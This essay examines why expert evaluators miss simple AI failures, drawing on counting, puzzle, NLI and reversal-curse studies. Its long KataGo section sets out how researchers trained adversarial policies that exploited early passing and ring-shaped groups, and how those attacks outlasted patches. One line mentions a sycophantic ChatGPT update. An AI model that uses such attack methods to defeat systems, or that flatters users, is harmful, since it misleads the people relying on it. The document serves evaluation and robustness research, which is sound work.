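# Why simple AI failures escape expert evaluators, and how to find them

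## What a simple model failure is and how testing can miss it

A simple AI failure is a wrong output on a task that most people can do and check without special training. Models that do expert work still make such errors. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which can write fluid dynamics simulations, gave the wrong answer when asked whether the string 11000 has an even or odd number of ones. These errors are now uncommon among the best models. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of 544 elementary questions correctly on a single try.

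Evaluators, the people or teams whose job is to find out what a model can and cannot do, look for these errors. They are often experts, but expertise has not always helped. For example, strong Go-playing programs had a simple flaw for years before anyone exposed it. Part of the explanation is arithmetic, which a very small task can show.

### A model that miscounts eleven words

Ask a model how many items a short list contains. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave the same 1,300 lists to seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. The lists had between three and fifteen items, with twenty lists at each length for each of five kinds of content. On common English nouns, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-32B, a model from 2024, scored like this:

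| Items in the list | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 85% | 65% | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |

With eleven items the model usually output 12.

The input space, which software testers call the input domain, is the set of all inputs a model could be given. For a language model, even a small part of this space is too large to test exhaustively. Ait Hou and colleagues drew their common words from a pool of 48 nouns, which can form about 900 quadrillion different ordered lists of eleven.

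Twenty lists per length were nevertheless enough to expose the problem, because the failing inputs cluster. A failure region is a set of related inputs on which the model tends to fail in the same way. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which reviews methods for spreading test inputs evenly, reports that failing inputs in ordinary software also tend to cluster, forming contiguous blocks or strips more often than isolated points. For Qwen 2.5-32B, the region is roughly lists that contain an odd number of common words, eleven or more.

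The failure depends on the model and on how the question is asked. When the lists held random strings of letters and digits, the same model got 55% right at eleven items and 90% at fifteen. Llama 3.1-70B showed no such alternation between odd and even, and its wrong answers were almost all too low. The failure almost disappeared when the prompt told Qwen to write out the items before giving the number.

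Testing also requires an oracle, which is whatever decides if an output is right. It can be an answer key, a crash, a rule or a human judge. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester must have some way to know that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out takes a lot of effort. This is called the oracle problem. It mostly doesn't apply to simple failures, so difficulty in checking answers is seldom why they go unnoticed. For example, when a program builds a list of eleven words to test counting, the right count is known in advance, and a child could confirm it.

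More often, the evaluator never runs a test that would reveal the failure. A blind spot is a part of the input space that an evaluator never tests, so it belongs to the evaluator and not to the model. Someone who tried Qwen 2.5-32B only on the lists of three, four, six and ten common words would have seen 80 correct answers out of 80, and might well have concluded that the model can count.

A failure's latency is the time between when it could first have been observed and when it was reported. Qwen 2.5 came out in 2024 and the table above in September 2026, so if nobody described the odd-length pattern in between, its latency was about two years.

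Newer models count better. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that all but the smallest of the recent models they tested counted lists of up to twenty items almost perfectly. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter in a list of four 27% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard tests of long inputs mostly require a model to find an item by its content, and rarely by its position. Letting models reason before answering helped the larger ones (one Qwen model went from 63% to 94% correct), but errors in counting back from the end remained frequent. An evaluator who concluded from the counting result that a model could handle lists would have had no reason to test whether it could find items by position.

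### The chance of hitting a failure region

Suppose a share q of the questions an evaluator might draw falls inside a failure region. One random draw misses the region with probability 1 − q. If the draws are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − q)^n. Either every draw misses or at least one hits, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The programming textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) derives the same expression for software that fails at random. If each run has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 41% in five runs and over 99% in 44.

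Suppose 1% of the questions users ask fall in the region. An evaluator who draws 300 user questions at random has about a 95% chance of finding it, because the probability of missing it is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction q of user questions fall in the region, a 95% chance of finding it takes roughly 3/q draws, or 300 when q is 1% and 3,000 when q is 0.1%.

If a panel of experts writes only questions that fall outside the region where a model fails, the probability q that any one question falls inside it is zero. The probability that at least one of 10,000 questions does so is 1 − (1 − q)^10,000, which is also zero, and it stays zero if the panel writes another 10,000 questions of the same kind.

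Sato measured a real case very close to this. GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers up to 126, then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. An evaluator who tested every product up to 99 × 99 would have asked 9,801 questions and recorded a perfect score. Sato objects that choosing 99 as the limit already reflects a human preconception about where the interesting cases end.

The share q depends as much on where the questions come from as on the model. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model to solve the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 randomly scrambled boards, but on a board one move from the solution it made a few wrong moves and then an illegal one. Boards within twenty moves of the solution would be common in a puzzle book for beginners,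 but only about one random board in three million is that close. By the formula, the 3,000 test boards had about a 0.1% chance of including one. The million training boards were scrambled the same way and probably included none either.

The formula makes three assumptions that may not hold. The first is that draws are independent, but ten thousand questions from one template are closer to a single draw than to ten thousand. The second is that the model always fails inside the region. If it fails on only 27% of tries there, the share of questions that produce an error drops from 1% to 0.27%, and 300 questions give a 56% chance of seeing an error instead of 95%. The third is that the oracle catches every error. Questions from real use come without answer keys, so someone has to read all 300 outputs carefully, which takes perhaps five hours at a minute each.

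Sampling real use can also miss failures. If a product's current users all write in English, an evaluator will not find a failure in Portuguese by sampling their questions, however large the sample.

### How a failure stays unreported

To an outsider, an unreported failure looks the same as no failure. A lack of reports can have quite different causes, which call for different searches.

Sometimes testing misses a failure because nobody thought of the test that would reveal it. In that case q is zero, and more effort of the same kind is wasted. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) observe that research on these failures typically begins with a simple, intuitive test, and that large systematic evaluations later confirm the result. Large evaluations therefore usually depend on someone first thinking of the simple test.

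Evaluators can catch more of these failures by using inputs they didn't think up themselves. These can come from a sample of real use, from outsiders with different habits, or from fuzzing, which means running a system on large numbers of random or mutated inputs and watching for failures. When the cases are small and orderly, an evaluator can run all of them from the smallest up, as Sato did. There are only 62 strings of ones and zeros with five characters or fewer, and 11000 is one of them. This works for parity and multiplication, where size has a clear meaning and a computer supplies the answers, but not for questions about a photograph.

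In other cases somebody did think of the test but assumed that the model would pass. Bhatia's article expresses this assumption, that a model trained on a million solutions can surely manage a board with one move left. The inference is sound for people, since anyone who can solve the hard boards can solve that one. Bhatia ran the test anyway, but an evaluator with a deadline might reasonably skip it. Random inputs are a poor remedy, as the one-in-three-million figure shows. A written list of basic abilities works better, provided that evaluators test every entry whether or not they expect a failure. Having an AI model write the easy tests may also help, because it removes most of the work that made skipping them sensible.

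Testing can also miss a failure that people already know about, because nobody has written a test for it. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting widely shared posts from X and Reddit that showed leading models making elementary mistakes. Evaluators can find such failures in complaints, support tickets and forum threads without having to search the input space. They can then turn each report into a test that runs on every new model. A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report, gives people who find a failure a reason to send it to someone who will write that test.

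An evaluator's records can show afterwards whether anyone thought of a test that wasn't run. If a dated test plan lists "count the items in a list" with no result beside it, somebody thought of the test and skipped it. If the plan doesn't list the test, probably nobody thought of it.

### Does every failure look obvious afterwards?

A sceptic can reply that this is unfair to evaluators. A test looks obvious once somebody has used it to show that a model miscounts eleven words, but people forget the thousands of equally obvious tests that found nothing.

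Psychologists call this effect hindsight bias. The online explainer *Hindsight bias* defines it as the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was, and describes a 1975 experiment. Students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas that had four possible outcomes. The experimenters told each of four groups that a different outcome was the "true" one, and told a fifth group nothing. The students then said how probable they would have thought each outcome. They tended to find the outcome they had heard about more foreseeable.

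*Complexity in simulation-based education*, a paper on training, cites a review that identified over 800 articles on hindsight bias, and notes that safety experts blame the bias for poor accident investigations. Attempts to replicate Baruch Fischhoff's founding 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them a preregistered study from 2025. Even so, the bias is well enough supported to take seriously, and warning people about it does little good.

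People who already know the answer cannot reliably judge whether evaluators should have seen a failure coming, so a definition of simple failure should not depend on that judgement. A better standard is whether an untrained person could have stated the test and checked the result beforehand. Knowing the outcome does not change the wording of "How many items are in this list?" or make the counting easier.

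*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, already uses a version of this standard. Each question must be clear, have a single answer and be solvable by people, among other conditions. Its developers assess difficulty for models separately, by running models on the questions. The best of eight models got 65.6% of the questions right at least once in three tries. Kelly and colleagues also require that a failure look absurd when it happens, a judgement that hindsight can bias.

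Counting a list and the puzzle with one move left both meet the standard. The string 11000 also meets it if the question avoids the word "parity". Another result from Ait Hou and colleagues does not. They corrected about a fifth of Qwen 2.5-32B's errors on the longer odd lengths by rescaling the output of one late layer, which no untrained person could have proposed or verified.

The standard works better on a family of tests than on a single input. Anyone could have suggested multiplying numbers up to two hundred and checking the results with a calculator, even though nobody would have named 127 × 82 in advance. If people disagree about a case, an evaluator can mix the failed questions with similar ones the model passed and see whether untrained readers can answer them without being told which are which.

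An evaluator can miss a simple failure without being careless, because an untrained person could state a practically unlimited number of tests and no team can run them all. A team that tested counting on lists of up to ten items and stopped there made a choice that many people would have made. But a team that planned no counting tests at all left out a whole ability, and could have noticed the gap without knowing how any model would score.

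## Simple failures that stood for years and what exposed them

The best-documented simple failure that experts missed comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Counting these empty points, called liberties, is one of the first things a beginner learns.

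David Wu released KataGo, a free Go program, in 2019. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that the best KataGo network they could test in 2022 played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human from about 128 visits per move (a visit is roughly one position examined). By 2022, professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for three years as a practice partner and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody before them had exploited the two flaws they found.

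### Training an opponent for one program

The project grew out of a board position that team member Michael Dennis had built to make KataGo fail. In a similar position printed in the paper, Black can win by following one rule: if White plays in the gap between two black groups, join those two at once, and otherwise join any other two. KataGo, playing both sides, lost as Black 40% of the time.

Such a position would hardly ever arise in a real game. To find out whether KataGo could lose from an empty board, the team trained a much smaller network, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. Go programs normally learn by playing themselves, but the adversary played only the victim and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The team therefore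 needed to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to read its weights.

A network that starts from random weights loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so it has a hard time learning anything. The team therefore first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, which are public, and switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half its games.

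### Passing too early

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the best KataGo network playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too soon. Training the adversary took about 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary took one corner and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that these stones were dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules used here, nobody removes them, and KataGo gets no points for an area that contains them. KataGo passed anyway, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted a win by 134 points on average when it was one move away from losing by 86.

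KataGo had trained under these same rules, and the team had switched off the options that make it pass as a polite human would. Both facts count against some people's suspicion that it was only being polite. A better reason to discount the flaw is that a little search removes it, since the adversary could no longer exploit it when KataGo used 32 visits or more.

Wang and colleagues also exposed this flaw without training an adversary, using a player that chose legal moves at random and passed whenever passing would win. An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to it when playing without search. Anyone who knew the rules could have suggested this test, and a programmer could have run it in an afternoon.

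### The patch and the second flaw

The team then added a rule that KataGo may pass only when passing can no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. (The patch also created a new weakness, because in some positions any move other than a pass loses stones.)

The team ran the whole training again with patched KataGo as the victim. The new adversary wins in a different way, by placing a small group that looks dead and letting KataGo's stones form a ring around it. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture. Someone who has played for a few months might see the danger in time. Most people don't play Go, so the case stretches the definition of a simple failure, but recognizing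 it takes only a beginner's knowledge of the game.

At 4,096 visits per move, far above human strength, patched KataGo lost 95.7% of 1,052 games to the adversary, and unpatched KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 2,223 processor-days, 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, although a version trained for about half as long already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

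A person could use the flaw once the adversary had found it. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team whom the Financial Times described as one level below the top amateur ranking, learned the method from the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, also lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero, another strong program that the adversary had not trained on.

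The adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games on the public server. An evaluator who looked for KataGo's weaknesses by matching it against stronger and stronger opponents would never have chosen this adversary.

### What Go players already knew

KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, recalled testing two other programs a couple of years earlier and finding that they had great trouble with circular groups. The Financial Times was therefore only partly right to call the weakness "previously unknown". By this account, the new development was a bot that tried to create such positions. Wang and colleagues learned of the earlier observations only after they had trained their bot.

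Wu proposed a cause in another online discussion. KataGo's network repeatedly passes information from each point on the board to its neighbours. It can count a group's liberties by adding them up along the connected stones, which works when the group branches like a tree. A ring has no end where the count can stop, so the same liberties are counted several times and the group looks much safer than it is. As evidence, Wu noted that the misjudgement disappears if the position is edited to break the ring while keeping the surrounded stones surrounded.

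Wu also estimated that vulnerable rings of this kind arise in fewer than one game in a thousand. At that rate they do little harm in ordinary play, so it was reasonable to treat them as a curiosity. But the share q of games that reach a failure region depends on who chooses the moves. The adversary built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, even in the ten of its losses that the team examined. Some people knew that KataGo misjudged these positions, but apparently nobody had tested whether an opponent could produce them at will.

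People had found KataGo's earlier weaknesses one at a time. For example, Go networks often misread ladders, long chases across the board that are the first tactic many beginners learn, and KataGo has a hand-written module to handle them. Developers can add a fix like this only after someone has found the weakness.

### Why the fix did not last

In December 2022 KataGo began training on positions with rings, in 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023 the original adversary had stopped winning when KataGo used even modest search. The team trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but built them in a different part of the board.

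Tests of the defences continued. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three. One was KataGo's own, training on positions built by hand. Another was an arms race in which attacker and defender took turns to train, for nine rounds. For the last, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on passing information between neighbouring points. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

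| Defended program | What the adversary exploited | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Needless gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Rings | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Rings | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none removed the weakness. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when that network searched 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, one newly trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The vision transformer's losses also suggest that KataGo's type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because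 a program trained that way only faces opponents that play the way it does. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so a current one may do better.

Each defence worked well against the attack it had trained on. The program from the nine rounds beat nearly all the adversaries it had already played. The new adversaries that beat it changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human player. A developer who had retested only the reported failure would have recorded it as fixed.

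The gift in the second row is a different flaw, in which KataGo lets the adversary take two stones for nothing and then cannot take one back because a rule forbids repeating a board position. The team found it by starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings. They had reported it to KataGo's developer by February 2024, about two months after the network they tested appeared. People were already searching for failures by then, and this one surfaced much faster.

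### Answering without reading the question

The Go flaws took a lot of computing to find. Other failures went undetected for years even though the tests that exposed them needed almost no computing, and one of these failures was in a test.

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the hypothesis "A man is asleep" is false. In 2015 researchers at Stanford published SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs. To build it, they showed photo captions to crowd workers, who wrote three hypotheses for each caption: one true, one false and one that the caption left open. Research groups competed on SNLI for more than two years, and the best scores rose well above 80%.

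*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple text classifier could choose the right label about 67% of the time from the hypothesis alone, without seeing the premise. Guessing would score about a third. The classifier could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. They often used words like "nobody" or "sleeping" in false sentences, and they wrote true ones by making the premise vaguer, for example by changing "guitar" to "instrument". Three leading models scored roughly 15 points lower on the questions the classifier got wrong than on the whole test.

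In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of check on ten datasets. On six of them, a model that never saw the premise did better than always guessing the most common label.

The outputs here were right, but the scores were misleading. A person who sees only "A man is asleep" can't tell whether it follows from a sentence they haven't read, so a model that often can is using something other than the meaning. In 2015, anyone could have suggested hiding the first sentence, a check that needed no new data and very little computing. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, had led the creation of SNLI, so knowing the dataset well evidently did not make the check come to mind sooner.

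### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can also say who her son is. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often cannot. OpenAI's GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given one of those parents and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time.

Such a gap could mean only that the web has more text about Tom Cruise than about his mother. To rule this out, the researchers trained models on invented facts, each in a single order, such as a description followed by the name of a fictional person. A version of GPT-3 gave the right name about 97% of the time when the question followed the order used in training. When the question reversed that order, its accuracy fell close to zero, and it gave the correct answer no higher probability than a random one. The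 failure is limited to facts learned in training, since models easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt.

GPT-3 came out in 2020, so the latency was about three years. Researchers ran many tests of factual knowledge in that time, but a test that asks for each fact in only one direction can't show the asymmetry. Several groups then noticed it at almost the same time. In August 2023, Anthropic researchers tracing which training texts affect an answer found that a text has almost no effect when its key phrases come in the opposite order. A separate study of artificial biographies reported a related result in September.

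It is less clear whether current models still have the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) reduced it by also training models on text with the word order reversed. The original celebrity questions are not a good test of newer models, because pages about the original paper now state the link between Cruise and Pfeiffer in both directions, and a model that reasons before answering can go through likely celebrities and check each one's mother. A clean test needs newly invented facts, taught in only one order. Most language models still learn by predicting the next word, so the weakness may well persist for facts that appear in only one order.

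### The same pattern in ordinary software

Experts also overlook simple tests when no neural network is involved. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 user-reported failures from five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users.

In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error correctly and then handled it badly. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code would have caught 58%. About a third of the catastrophic failures came from trivial mistakes, such as error-handling code that was empty or contained only a programmer's note to finish it later. These systems had skilled developers and extensive tests, but error-handling code runs only after something else has gone wrong,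 which is rare in normal use, just as a ring of stones is rare in normal games of Go.

Yuan and colleagues knew how each failure had turned out, so hindsight may have inflated the figure of 58%. But they also turned three of the trivial mistakes into rules for an automatic checker and ran it on the code of nine systems. Developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the bugs and bad practices it found, a result that hindsight cannot explain.

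### How long the failures lasted

Most of these failures stood for two or three years. The starting dates are rough, and those for KataGo are based on the assumption that the earliest public networks had the same flaws as the ones the team tested.

| Failure | Could first have been seen | Reported | Latency | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo passes too early when playing without search | 2019 | 2022 | About 3 years | An adversary trained against it |
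| KataGo misjudges rings of stones | 2019 | 2022 as an exploit; others had seen the misjudgement earlier | About 3 years as an exploit | Repeating the training after a patch |
| KataGo gives away two stones | December 2023 or earlier | By February 2024 | 2 months or more | Repeating it from an earlier starting point |
| SNLI is partly solvable without the premise | 2015 | 2018 | About 2½ years | Hiding the premise |
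| Models cannot reverse facts they have learned | 2020 | 2023 | About 3 years | Asking in the opposite order |
| Qwen 2.5-32B miscounts longer odd-length lists | 2024 | 2026 | About 2 years | Testing every length from 3 to 15 |

Every row describes a failure that somebody eventually found. The same is true of better-known cases, such as vocabulary tokens that models could not repeat, the sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025 and software flaws that lasted for decades. Leaving out undiscovered failures makes latencies look shorter than they are. If ten failures have existed since 2020 and evaluators found six of them within three years, a list of those six would suggest that failures last at most three years, even though the other four have already lasted six.

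The column of methods that exposed the failures is also incomplete. It lists only successes, so readers can't tell how many people trained an adversary or reversed a question and found nothing.

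## Why experts do not think of the test

Asking a model for a fact in reverse order, or hiding half of a test question, takes little computing and no special knowledge. Skilled people still went two or three years without trying either. One explanation assumes no carelessness on anyone's part:

1. Evaluators test where they are unsure of the result.
2. They judge how likely a model is to fail by how hard the task would be for a person.
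3. When a model succeeds at a hard task, they expect it to succeed at easier ones.
4. Models do not follow the human order of difficulty.

If all of this is true, easy tasks go untested and models fail at some of them. But the evidence is uneven. Much of it comes from volunteers rather than professional evaluators, and the last statement is too strong.

### Skipping tests that seem certain to pass

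Skipping a test whose result seems certain is usually good sense. Information theory puts a number on this. If an evaluator gives a model probability p of passing a test, the information to expect from running it, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A test that a model has an even chance of passing yields 1 bit of information on average. At a 99% chance of passing, it yields 0.08 bits, and at 99.9% about 0.01. Benchmark developers follow similar reasoning when they discard questions that models already answer correctly. But the calculation is only as accurate as the evaluator's estimate of the chance of passing. If the model actually fails a quarter of the time, a test that the evaluator expects to yield 0.01 bits yields 0.81.

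The psychologist Peter Wason studied a related habit in a 1960 experiment. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each one fitted. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" would typically propose 8, 10, 12, hear that it fitted, and become more confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so proposing 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was too narrow.

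In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha named this habit of testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts a "yes" the positive test strategy. They argued that the strategy is often reasonable, because a positive test can still prove a hypothesis wrong. The strategy fails when the hypothesis is too narrow, because every case the hypothesis covers also fits the true rule.

Suppose an evaluator hypothesizes that a model fails on hard questions. Asking hard questions is then a positive test of that hypothesis, even though the evaluator is trying to make the model fail. It may show that the model can handle some of them, but it can't reveal a failure on an easy question.

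Testing hard questions can be an efficient way to find failures, even when most of the errors users meet are on easy ones. Suppose a model fails on 20% of hard questions and 2% of easy ones. A hard question is then ten times as likely to expose a failure, but if users ask fifty easy questions for every hard one, five out of six of the errors they meet will be on easy questions.

In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) ran two experiments with participants of varying expertise and found substantial evidence of the positive test strategy in software testing. For a program that accepts ages from 0 to 120, entering 35 is a positive test, and entering −5 or a word is a negative one. In other studies of this kind, for every test that challenged a program, testers ran about four meant to show that it worked. Expertise and a more complete specification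 reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

These results are also the best objection to the claim that evaluators test where they are unsure, because the software testers spent most of their effort on cases they expected to pass. Software testers probably differ from AI evaluators because they have a specification, a document that lists what a program should do. They can work through it line by line, including the lines that look trivial. A general-purpose language model has no such list, so nothing prompts an evaluator to check whether it can count eleven words.

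### Judging difficulty by human standards

To decide where a model might fail, an evaluator needs some idea of what is hard for it, and the obvious guide is what is hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed that people find an AI system's results especially informative when it fails at a task that people find easy or succeeds at one that people find hard. In their laboratory experiments, participants expected tasks that are hard for people to be hard for the AI too. This distorted their beliefs about the AI in predictable ways and could lead them to decide poorly about whether to use it.

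The same projection works well on people, because calculus depends on addition and schools teach addition first. In another laboratory experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's.

Neither experiment tested professional evaluators, who could fairly object that volunteers in a laboratory know little about AI. Evaluators have seen models make silly mistakes, and many expect strange patterns of success and failure. But knowing that human difficulty is a poor guide doesn't give them a better one, so an evaluator who expects surprises among the easy tasks still has to decide which ones to try.

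Asking a model which problems are hard doesn't help much either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study based on a graduate economics exam, asked models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The models recognized the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked how often they answered correctly. Adding an irrelevant detail hurt performance most on problems the models had rated easy.

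### From one right answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalize from what they have seen a model do. They call this the human generalization function and write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered a different question, x′.

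They collected the data in an online survey. A participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. The participant then saw how a model had answered another question, and could revise the estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, without learning which model was involved. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks chosen because language models did poorly on them.

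Most randomly chosen pairs changed nobody's mind. For example, a right answer about a television sitcom has no bearing on arithmetic. The team therefore ran the survey in stages, and after each stage used BERT, a small language model, to pick pairs more likely to change people's estimates. This produced 18,972 judgements. BERT also learned to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it could tell them apart about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model had answered the first question correctly.

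Some of the revisions were badly wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that a basic arithmetic question would also be answered correctly. Meta's Llama-2 70B solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong. In another case, the model correctly answered a question about which footballer was playing in which position, then failed an almost identical one.

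To score how well people's expectations fitted a given model, Vafa and colleagues used a weighted accuracy:

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the person's estimate, and y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Confidence therefore earns credit when the model is right, and doubt earns credit when it is wrong. The weight α sets how much the wrong answers count. Someone who gains 1 by relying on a right answer and α by avoiding a wrong one should rely on the model whenever b is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 that threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%, which would suit a setting such as medical advice. The team averaged the score over 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT's predictions in place of new participants, and divided it by the highest score possible. These are the results for four of the eight models:

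| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. When α is 99, wrong answers determine nearly all of the score, so it is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4 was right more often, so people more often saw a right answer first, and their confidence carried over to questions it then got wrong.

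People were no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than those of much weaker models. That result is firmer than the reversal, which is easy to overstate because GPT-4 differs from Alpaca, one of the weaker models, by only 0.013 at the 99% threshold. By this measure, people were on average a little over 60% confident in each model on the questions it got wrong. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes the number of errors from the comparison, so GPT-4 could come last while making far fewer errors.

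The survey didn't sort questions by difficulty, so its support for the inference from hard tasks to easier ones comes mainly from examples like the economics problem. Dreyfuss and Raux tested the role of difficulty more directly. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) add in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that people expect an AI system to be good at everything. They had 203 online workers answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics in sets of twelve. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Those who never saw the real scores put the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, and other people only 0.8 points above. The workers also expected the AI's performance to vary less across question types than a person's.

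Professional evaluators may reason differently from the people surveyed. In the survey data, a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change someone's mind, so an evaluator who has just watched a model miscount a list may well start testing other easy tasks. Assuming that a model can do easy tasks because it can do hard ones therefore does the most harm before anyone has seen a simple failure. Vafa and colleagues also note that people's expectations may change as they get to know the models better, and their survey is now more than two years old.

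### How far models follow the human order

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of whether models fail where people expect them to. It tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, the most capable being GPT-4, on five kinds of task: adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions, and transforming text, for example by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order.

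Volunteers, most of them not experts, estimated how likely people were to fail at such questions. The researchers used these estimates to give each question a difficulty between 0 and 100. Rearranging the letters "efe" into a word had a difficulty of 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 had a difficulty of 35. Each model then answered the questions in 15 different wordings.

Models failed even on easy questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of the easiest questions right on any task. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

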